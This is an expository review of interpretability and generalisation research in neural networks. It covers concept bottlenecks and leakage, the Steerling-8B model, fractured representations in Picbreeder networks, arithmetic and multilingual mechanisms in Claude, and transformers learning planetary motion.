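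Post-hoc tools can sometimes do this too. Researchers found the modular-addition mechanism and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in networks that were already trained. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such successes are not guaranteed, because nothing in ordinary training makes a network develop parts that match an explanation. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that represents the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features. Even a correct explanation covers only one network, and another training run could produce an equally accurate network with a contradictory explanation.

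They call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training ensures five things:

1. The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes those variables.
3. The changes are of a kind that the network met in training.
4. The human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
5. The variables account for a large enough share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

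Engineers can try to make a network interpretable by constraining the concepts it computes with, its weights (by forcing most of them to zero), or the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Constraining the concepts is the most direct way to make a network use human concepts, because people choose them before training starts.

### The concept bottleneck

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. The network first turns its input x into scores for a list of named concepts c, and then computes its answer y from those scores alone:

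x → c → y

Each training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the right answer. When engineers train both steps together, they minimise a joint loss:

L = L_answer + k · L_concept

L_answer is the error in the answer, L_concept is the error in the concept scores, and k sets how much the concept error counts. If k is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names, and the concept layer is an ordinary hidden layer. A larger k makes the network match the concept labels more closely, even if its answers become less accurate.

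Suppose a network grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee, using two concepts with scores from 0 to 1:

grade = 0.4 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 1.5 × (narrowed joint)

For one patient, the network scores bone spurs at 0.2 and narrowing at 0.8, which gives a grade of 2.0. A radiologist sees obvious bone spurs in the image and changes the bone spur score to 1, which raises the grade to 3.6. Her correction is an intervention in the causal sense. With an ordinary network, she could reject the answer but not correct the step that went wrong.

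The bottleneck can also make a network less accurate, because information that isn't on the list of concepts should never reach the answer. If two patients differ only in something the list leaves out, the network gives them the same grade. Koh and colleagues were among those who raised this concern, and in 2022 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a looser version of the bottleneck to recover accuracy.

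### When concept scores carry a hidden message

A network trained to answer correctly can bypass the bottleneck by encoding extra information in the concept scores. This is called leakage, and Madsen and colleagues trace the idea to 2021 work by Mahinpei and colleagues. Their example is a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender.

We can make up numbers to see how this might work. A language model has to choose between "he" and "she" in articles about athletes, and it scores "sports" at 0.90 when the athlete is a man and 0.80 when the athlete is a woman. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that both articles are about sport, which is true. But the answer layer can compute

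40 × (score − 0.85)

which is +2 for the men and −2 for the women. After the usual conversion to probabilities, the model picks "he" 88 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second.

Leakage also spoils corrections. If an editor sees the score of 0.80 and raises it to 1 because the article is certainly about sport, the formula gives +6 and the probability of "he" rises to 99.8 percent. The arithmetic of the explanation is still right, since the "sports" score caused the change, but the name "sports" no longer describes everything the score does. The model fails only the fourth of the five conditions.

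One fix is to train the two steps separately. Koh and colleagues trained the answer step on the true concept labels instead of the network's own scores. A true label is the same for every article about sport, so the answer step never learns to use a difference between 0.80 and 0.90.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove this message, but it would also discard real uncertainty, and a long list of concepts could still carry other messages. Twenty yes-or-no concepts unrelated to the answer can form over a million patterns, enough to encode a lot of information.

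Other designs handle the information left over from the named concepts separately. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a channel of unnamed concepts to generative models, along with a penalty for overlap between named and unnamed concepts. The named concepts are then less likely to carry hidden information, but the output no longer depends on them alone.

### Steerling-8B

Early concept vocabularies for language models were narrow, with far fewer concepts than a general language model needs. In 2025, for example, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for classifying reviews and for sorting news stories into categories such as sport and business.

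Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released a much larger one in February 2026. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write one token after another. It uses about 33,000 named concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. To get them, the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged about 500 million tags into a list, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text.

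Madsen and colleagues showed human raters words typical of a concept and asked how well different names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for human-written names and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. This is good evidence that people can understand the list, but it doesn't show that the network uses each concept in the sense its name describes.

A language model ends its computation with a vector h, and the score for each possible next token y is h · W_y, where W_y is a vector belonging to that token. Steerling splits h into three parts:

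h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by its score, and û is the same for about 100,000 concepts that the network discovers during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the token's score splits exactly:

h · W_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

This lets a user rank the concepts by how much each contributed to a word. But the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original vector. In Koh's design, information can reach the answer only through the concepts, whereas Steerling passes all of it through and labels as much as it can. Training randomly deletes parts of the residual to push the network to rely on the concepts.

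Guide Labs tested a real bottleneck, with no residual, in a smaller model of about a billion parameters. The model's error was clearly higher throughout training than with the residual, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, reached only about 31 percent instead of 36. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the large model after training made little difference on several tasks. However, that model was trained with the residual, and parts of the residual were removed only some of the time.

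### How much goes through the names?

By the company's measure, the residual carries about 12 percent of Steerling's prediction, or 11 percent after the model is trained to follow instructions. The share that bypasses the named concepts is at least that large, because the other 88 or 89 percent includes discovered concepts as well as named ones.

People have to work out afterwards what the discovered concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some that are quite clear, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. But naming them is still post-hoc interpretation, which an interpretability constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

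The measure can also overstate how much the concepts contribute, because it ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. By size, the concepts account for 90% of the contributions. But the final score is 2, and it would be 1 without the residual, so the residual supplies half of it.

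To limit leakage, the company often replaced the network's concept scores with the true labels early in training, as Koh and colleagues had done, but phased this out so that the finished model could run on its own scores. It also penalised overlap between named concepts and the other parts. The measured overlap between named and discovered concepts still nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86. Even a value of zero wouldn't rule out a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, because the measure compares the named concepts (k̂) with the discovered ones (û) and doesn't measure what k̂ itself encodes.

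Steering, the company's term for changing a concept's strength to influence the text, worked poorly at first. Madsen and colleagues found that it made the chosen concept more noticeable than a written instruction did, but it considerably reduced fluency, and changing some less common concepts had no effect at any strength. They concluded that the network's training had never included such changes, which violates their third condition. After they added short phases of practice, both the concept scores and the fluency improved. People therefore can't necessarily use a readable part to control the network.

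The table compares Steerling with other small open models. The averages cover seven tests for the base models and six for the versions that follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
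| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, since it also works by filling in blanks. It used about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher as a base model and 21 points higher after instruction training. The interpretability constraint may not be the cause of this gap, because Madsen and colleagues say they used too little mathematics and code and hid too much of the text for much of the first training run.

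All of Steerling's scores, including the measures of interpretability, come from the company that built it. Another language model rated how well concepts' vectors matched their names, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model", which seems fair.

Changing a labelled concept's score at the last step of *Steerling-8B*, while keeping the residual fixed, changes the output by exactly the predicted amount. A forum commenter's worry that the concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions is therefore wrong if taken literally. But the concepts come after the layers that do most of the computation. The answer may already be determined by then, and the split into concepts doesn't show how the network computed it.

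### Symbols as checkpoints

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes a similar complaint about concept bottlenecks in general. A single readable layer shows only one moment in a long computation, so if the answer is wrong, an auditor can't tell which step caused it. Yang proposes placing several readable checkpoints throughout the computation, made of symbolic components like those in a hybrid. People should be able to understand each checkpoint without extra tools, and changing its value should change everything that depends on it.

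One of his examples is a system that handles refund requests. The network reads the customer's message, and the system produces the refund amount as an explicit value before it pays anything. A company can inspect that value and lower it if it is too high. By his account, post-hoc tools would recover the reason only after the output existed.

Yang presents a limited number of readable checkpoints as the weakest commitment that would make language models auditable. The rest of the network can stay opaque and efficient. He thinks a fully readable model would not be capable enough, because large networks use superposition to store far more concepts than they have dimensions, and limiting each dimension to one concept would give up most of that capacity.

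The refund example supports a weaker claim than he wants, since checking the amount takes only one checkpoint. Several checkpoints would help to find out why the amount was wrong, but that is harder to arrange. To show that several are needed, he cites a theoretical result that any efficiently computable function breaks down into simpler steps. But people need not have names for those steps. For example, the small network that learned modular addition follows a very orderly procedure, but its intermediate values are cosines that nobody would have put on a list of concepts.

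Reasoning shortcuts are a counterexample to his further claim that symbolic representations are understandable "by construction", because a symbol can have a clear name and still respond to the wrong things. An auditor can learn exactly what will be paid by checking the refund amount, but checking a symbol for "customer received a damaged item" shows only that the network produced that symbol.

Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges several obstacles. Nobody has a symbolic system broad enough to match a general language model, and he points to Cyc as evidence that people can't write one by hand. Existing methods for combining networks with symbols mostly follow a fixed procedure for one task. It is also unclear which knowledge belongs in exact rules and which in a network. Rules can determine whether code has valid syntax, for example, but similarity in meaning between two words is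 a matter of degree.

### A readable layer on tacit understanding

If this route works, part of the network's understanding should become symbolic in Freeborn's sense, because people could inspect and correct the concepts. How the network computes the concept scores would remain tacit.

Symbolic misalignment should therefore shrink the most. An Othello network with this constraint would have to represent discs as black or white, even if "mine" and "yours" were more convenient for choosing moves. Representational fragmentation should also shrink in the readable part, where each concept has its own vector. Madsen and colleagues found that as they trained models with more computation, concepts matched their names better and named concepts were better separated from discovered ones.

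Interpretability constraints could expose proxy dependence, but wouldn't remove it by themselves. A cow classifier could still rely on grass, but "grass" would appear among the concepts behind its answer, so an engineer could remove it or collect better photographs. Leakage could defeat this by hiding information about the grass in the score for "cow".

The constraint does little about non-reducibility. Steerling builds its final vector from at most 160 concepts at a time, plus the residual. A list of those concepts' contributions can be completely accurate without containing any general principle. Local fracturing should also persist, since a small change to the input can still flip a concept score.

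An interpretability constraint mainly helps people understand a network, and the network improves only if they act on what they find. The other three routes, scale, causal structure and symbolic rules, are meant to improve the network's own understanding.

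## Does more scale replace the patchwork with a general model?

A larger network usually gives better answers. Defenders of scale expect this to happen because the network's separate rules merge into a few general ones, while critics expect the network to pick up more local rules until they cover almost every question people ask.

We can't tell which of these happened from ordinary test scores. Suppose a network adds numbers from 0 to 99 using tricks that each work for a ten-by-ten block of sums, so it needs 100 tricks to cover all 10,000 sums. A small network with 60 tricks scores 60 percent. A larger one scores 100 percent whether it has all 100 tricks or has learned to carry digits. To distinguish these two cases, researchers have to test a sum that no trick covers, such as 140 + 230, or look inside the network. To find out what scale does, they also have to compare networks of different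 sizes, and few studies have done so.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) put the critics' view as the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. Fracture is close to what Freeborn calls non-reducibility, and entanglement to what he calls representational fragmentation. Kumar and colleagues use "representational optimism"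 for the belief that good representations develop by themselves as data and computation grow.

Their main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network generated each picture by taking in each pixel's position and returning its colour, and breeding mutated and recombined these networks. Visitors had no fixed goal and followed whatever looked interesting. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

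Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second copy of those layers from random weights by gradient descent until it produced an almost identical skull. Since a pixel's position is the only input, each picture shows a network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so we can see how the network builds up the skull.

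In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A neuron that computes a bell curve such as e^(−x²) is enough to produce this symmetry, because the curve has the same value at x and −x, so anything built on it alone is the same on both sides. The trained network had the same kinds of neuron available but shows no symmetry until its last layer. It draws the two sides separately, using many patterns that look nothing like a skull.

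Changing one weight at a time shows the difference. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images. To check whether the trained network had orderly features hidden in combinations of neurons, they also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not.

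These results weaken the argument that compression leads to understanding. The shortest description of one skull does not need a separate setting for the mouth, because the mouth never moves in the data. A network could therefore compress its data very well and still be hard to adapt.

But the comparison doesn't show what scale does, because Kumar and colleagues trained each network on one picture and didn't vary the size of the network or the amount of data. The evolved network also benefited from far more human guidance. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce varied pictures that people find compelling. Gradient descent received only the pixel colours of one skull, which aren't enough to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical or that mouths open. Kumar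 and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. That experiment would bear most directly on scale, but they leave it to future work.

Gradient descent may not be the cause of fracture either. In a 2011 experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at one target encourages fracture, whatever the method.

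### Follow-ups on small networks

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) varied one aspect of size, the number of layers. The researchers trained networks to draw Picbreeder images and removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The share of weights that passed this test was highest at one depth for each picture and fell quickly with fewer or more layers.

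More depth therefore made the organisation worse beyond a certain point. This is weak evidence about language models, since depth is only one way to enlarge a network and each of these networks again learned only a single picture. The score is also crude, because a weight that does nothing passes the test.

Another of their results favours the optimists. When they kept the architecture the same and used a better optimisation method, the loss fell and the organisation score rose, whereas the skull experiment showed that performance and organisation do not always go together.

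Two of Kumar's co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have also worked on a remedy. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues train one network alongside a second, which they call a unified factored organizer, that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. They penalise the first network when its activity is hard to reconstruct, which pushes it towards regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than an ordinary one.

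They also tested the method on a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, using division modulo 97, a task related to modular addition. With weight decay alone, the network in a typical run fitted the training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. The fastest version of the new method, combined with weight decay, generalised in about one twelfth as many steps, comparing median runs and counting only the transformer's own training steps. Both networks were the same size and both reached a general solution, so a suitable pressure during training produced the kind of solution the optimists hope to get from scale. Whether this would work on a large language model is unknown.

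A defender of scale might ask why the inside of a network matters if its answers are right. Lehman and Stanley's answer is that it affects what happens when the network learns something new. Take the function y = |x|, which is a V shape. A network can represent it as

y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1.

One number, k, sets the slope on both sides of zero. If we train this network on positive x until the slope there is 1.2, training can change k, which changes the left side to match. Training the slope back to 1 restores both sides. In a network with entangled weights, training on the right side can disturb the left, and restoring the original slope on the right may not repair it.

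Lehman and Stanley ran many such cycles and then measured the error on the side they had never retrained. Networks with the hand-built unified structure forgot much less than ordinary trained ones. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images. But gradient descent can break the shared structure if the new slope is too far from the old one, which limits the advantage.

This is good evidence that two networks that give the same answers can differ in how well they learn. It also separates fracture from entanglement. A network with a completely independent slope for each side would be fractured but not entangled. Training it on the right side wouldn't make it forget the left, but nothing it learned on the right would carry over to the left.

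### How language models add

Language models are many thousands of times larger than these networks. Behavioural tests can give a first hint of fracture in them. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, how many things a person has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but answered 10 each time when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets such questions right whatever the objects.

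This improvement fits both views. GPT-4 may have one procedure for adding any kind of object, or separate procedures that now cover animals as well as stationery. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and also report newer failures. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. It often changed a word it should have left alone, apparently to keep the sentence grammatical, so the failure might reflect a strong bias towards grammatical text more than a missing general rule. Examples like these also go out of date quickly. If critics treat every failure as a sign of fracture and every success as better coverage, no behavioural test could count against their view, so we have to look inside the models.

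In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open language models, ranging from about 6 to 70 billion parameters, do arithmetic. They found a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as a result falling in a certain range, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. Many of these small increases combine to make the correct answer the most likely. A tenfold increase in size evidently doesn't guarantee a single procedure, but the models also differed in their training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

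In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size that Anthropic released in October 2024. To trace its calculations, they built a more readable imitation of the model with 30 million features, many of which respond to concepts people can name. They then checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the real model.

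For 36 + 59, Claude uses two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer and concludes that it is near 92.
- The other looks up the last digits and concludes that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the method they had traced.

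Kumar and colleagues cite this as another example of heuristics in place of a unified algorithm, but the last-digit mechanism is much more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The feature for 6 + 9 also responds in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year was 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

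Claude uses several mechanisms for one sum, which looks like fracture, but it also reuses one mechanism for sums in very different settings, which GPT-3 seemed not to do when it counted chickens. People who add by column also combine a memorised table with a procedure for carrying, and we wouldn't say they fail to understand addition. It matters more whether the mechanisms together cover all sums, including much longer ones, and we can't tell that from the two-digit sums in this study.

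Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. This selection could make the model look tidier than it is, since tangled calculations are presumably harder to trace.

### Taxi routes and moving balls

Researchers can look for a learned street map as well as a learned rule of arithmetic. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York and then asked them for new routes. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations. The networks also performed poorly when the researchers forced them to take detours.

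The largest of these networks had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the study did not test how the map changes with size. It did find that networks trained on random journeys implied a more coherent map than networks trained on the shortest routes. The shortest routes include few of the streets that a detour requires, so training on more of them might not help much.

In a 2024 study, Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple physical laws, varying both the number of parameters and the number of videos. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the training range. They also got better at predicting new combinations of familiar elements when trained on more varied examples. But they failed outside the training range, and making them larger didn't fix this.

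When they failed, the models seemed to imitate the most similar training video, matching it by colour before size, speed or shape. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so this is strong evidence that the models hadn't learned a general law of motion. Because the researchers varied model size, their study also bears more directly on scale than the taxi study does. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and learned only from these simulations. A much larger generator trained on ordinary video is trained on far more kinds of motion, so we can't infer its limits from theirs.

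### One concept in several languages

The best evidence that scale merges fragments comes from how models handle different languages. A model could learn that "large" is the opposite of "small" separately in English, French and Chinese, or learn it once and translate the result. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in all three languages. The model used shared features for smallness and for taking an opposite, and separate features to track the language.

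The researchers tested this by replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever language it was working in. The same kind of swap could change the adjective from "small" to "hot", or change only the language of the answer. This is close to a factored representation, because each part can change without disturbing the others. The sharing was incomplete, though. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagram of every calculation. English also works as a kind of default, because the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words.

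To measure sharing more generally, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded which features were active for each version. They divided the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activates four features and its French translation activates four, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/5, or 60 percent. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active for almost any text.

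Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The gain was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages. This matters because Chinese shares no alphabet with them, so a model can't recognise a word and its translation as related just from their spelling.

The defenders of scale predicted this sort of change, and the critics' picture of wider coverage with the same fragmentation doesn't explain it. But the evidence compares two models, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of either. Commercial models of different sizes can also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the whole cause. The parts that merged were also mainly concepts. A model could have a single concept of "five" across languages and still add fives by several different tricks.

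### A shared format for many tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a common mechanism. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialised processes work separately in the brain, and that information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared "workspace". The researchers asked whether Anthropic's language models have representations that play a similar role.

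They started with what a model might say. For every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change in the activity h at layer ℓ affects the activity at the last layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

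Multiplying the result by the model's output weights gives a score for each word. The average is over many contexts, so it identifies activity that makes a word generally available to the model, even if the model never outputs that word in the current context.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

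If a model has a single shared representation of "France", replacing it with the one for "China" should change the answer to every question about France. The researchers tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, including questions about a country's capital, language or continent. They swapped each pair in the same way whatever the question. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or whether their method fails to find them.

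Forty percent is impressive given that each answer had to become the model's first choice, but separate mechanisms could still explain many of the other cases. Another experiment did find separate mechanisms. In it, the model read a Spanish passage and then answered questions about it, with the direction for "Spanish" replaced by the one for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
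|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages partway? | Yes | Yes |

The first four tasks use a shared representation of the language, but continuing the text and spotting a switch don't depend on it. Results were similar across eight passages. Gurnee and colleagues call the latter two tasks automatic and compare them to what people do without deliberate attention.

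Whether this counts as fracture depends on the standard. It does for Kumar and colleagues, who want a network to represent each regularity once, because the language of a passage affects behaviour by more than one route. But a model doesn't need to name a language to continue writing in it, and a fast separate route may be an advantage, as Queloz and Beckmann argued when they objected to the word "fractured". The tasks that require flexible use of a fact share the format, and sharing helps most in those tasks. But the format accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

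The paper also compares models of different sizes. When told to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models tended to represent the idea in the shared format more often. That suggests better control over the format, but not necessarily fewer separate rules. On 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, swapping that step for another changed the answer as intended in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. With so few questions, chance could plausibly produce a gap of this size. The method might also work better on some models than on others. *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, applies the method to a small example on an open model, but the size comparisons use only Anthropic's own models.

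### What a test of scale would need

On present evidence, larger models share more of their concepts between contexts, and some of their mechanisms are general enough to be used for many tasks. This counts against the view that scale only adds fragments. But none of these studies follows a skill through models of increasing size and finds one rule replacing a patchwork. The clearest case of such a change is still modular addition, where the network's size was fixed.

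The answer may differ between abilities within the same model. If language models are the mix of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe, scale could produce a general mechanism for arithmetic but leave legal reasoning as a patchwork, or the reverse.

A cleaner test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same data and measure how long a description each network's solution needs for the same skill. Beckmann and Queloz report that this kind of complexity typically falls when a small network moves from memorising to generalising. If scale merges rules, the description should stop growing, or even shrink, as the network masters more cases, whereas it should keep growing if scale only widens coverage. The test should also include cases outside the training range, as Kang and colleagues did, because a complete set of local rules can perform perfectly well inside that range.

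Even a clear success on a common skill would leave one of the critics' predictions untested. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to persist longest at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. GPT-4 had presumably seen many simple sums, and the idea of "large" occurs constantly in every language Claude was trained on. But a new scientific hypothesis may appear in only a handful of papers, and making the model larger does not increase that number.

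## Does built-in structure keep its advantage as data and computation grow?

Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first and then lose its advantage as computation grows. Testing this requires training structured and generic systems at several sizes to see whether the gap between them closes. Planetary orbits are a good first test because we know the law that governs them, and researchers have tried to recover it from both very small and very large datasets.

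### Three attempts at planetary motion

Freeborn used a tiny dataset from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's late sixteenth-century observations of Mars. It has 12 oppositions, which are moments when the Earth passes between Mars and the Sun, and 10 further constraints from triangulation. One version of his system fits unconstrained curves to Mars's longitude and latitude in the sky. It reproduces the recorded positions and captures the regular interval at which Mars and the Earth line up, but nothing in it corresponds to the shape of an orbit.

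The other version assumes that Mars travels on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Training adjusts only a few quantities, such as the period, the orientation and the eccentricity, which is zero for a circle. Training gave an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days.

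This is only partly a rediscovery of Kepler's ellipse, because Freeborn built the elliptical shape into the model. The ratio of an ellipse's width to its length is √(1 − e²), where e is the eccentricity. Here the ratio is 0.995, so the orbit is within half a percent of a circle, but the Sun is off-centre by nearly 10 percent of the orbit's longest radius. The data therefore mainly determined how far off-centre the Sun is. Freeborn concedes that the system only fits values within a family already known to be right, and answers that Kepler also worked within a restricted range of shapes. That is partly fair, but Kepler had to reject combinations of circles before he reached the ellipse, while the network could only fit ellipses.

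One would expect built-in structure to win with only 22 data points. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a generic network far more data. They simulated 10 million solar systems and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

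They then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that already worked with forces should need few examples to learn this, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five didn't contain r.

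As a control, they trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The control had an unfair advantage, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a network given only positions can hardly infer it. But distance can be calculated directly from the positions, so this advantage doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

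Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, whose network did recover the law of gravity from thirty years of real data on the Sun, the planets and their major moons. Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's laws of motion, so their network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

### How little structure is enough?

Building in the laws of motion helps a lot. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the weakest assumptions that would lead a transformer to Newton's force, starting with the bins. Each bin starts out with a random vector, so nothing in the vectors indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Training only partly fixed this in Vafa's network. A linear probe could recover coordinates from its token vectors with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a network that represents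 coordinates imprecisely can't compute distances accurately.

In a smaller experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. More data improved the map, but longer token vectors helped only up to about eight numbers. Using fewer bins was the most effective change.

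The network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off. They added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tested.

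The network now predicted well, but it still didn't represent the force precisely. That took a restriction on how many past positions it could use. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, and over a short time step Δt we have approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

Two positions are therefore enough if the network works out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues compared networks that could use 2 positions with networks that could use 100, and probed each for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

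| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A very small change to the design, in how many past positions the network sees, determined which model of the solar system it learned. The network fits an ellipse and continues it when given a long history, as Kepler would have done, but computes a force when given two positions, as Newton would have.

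However, limiting the history to two positions relies on prior knowledge of the physics. Two is the right number because Newton's equation is second order, and a researcher who didn't know the equation would have to try several lengths and keep the best. Choosing by accuracy would have led to Kepler's ellipses, because the long history predicted best, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. It is also not very surprising that a network given only two positions finds a force, because it can't predict accurately without something equivalent to the acceleration.

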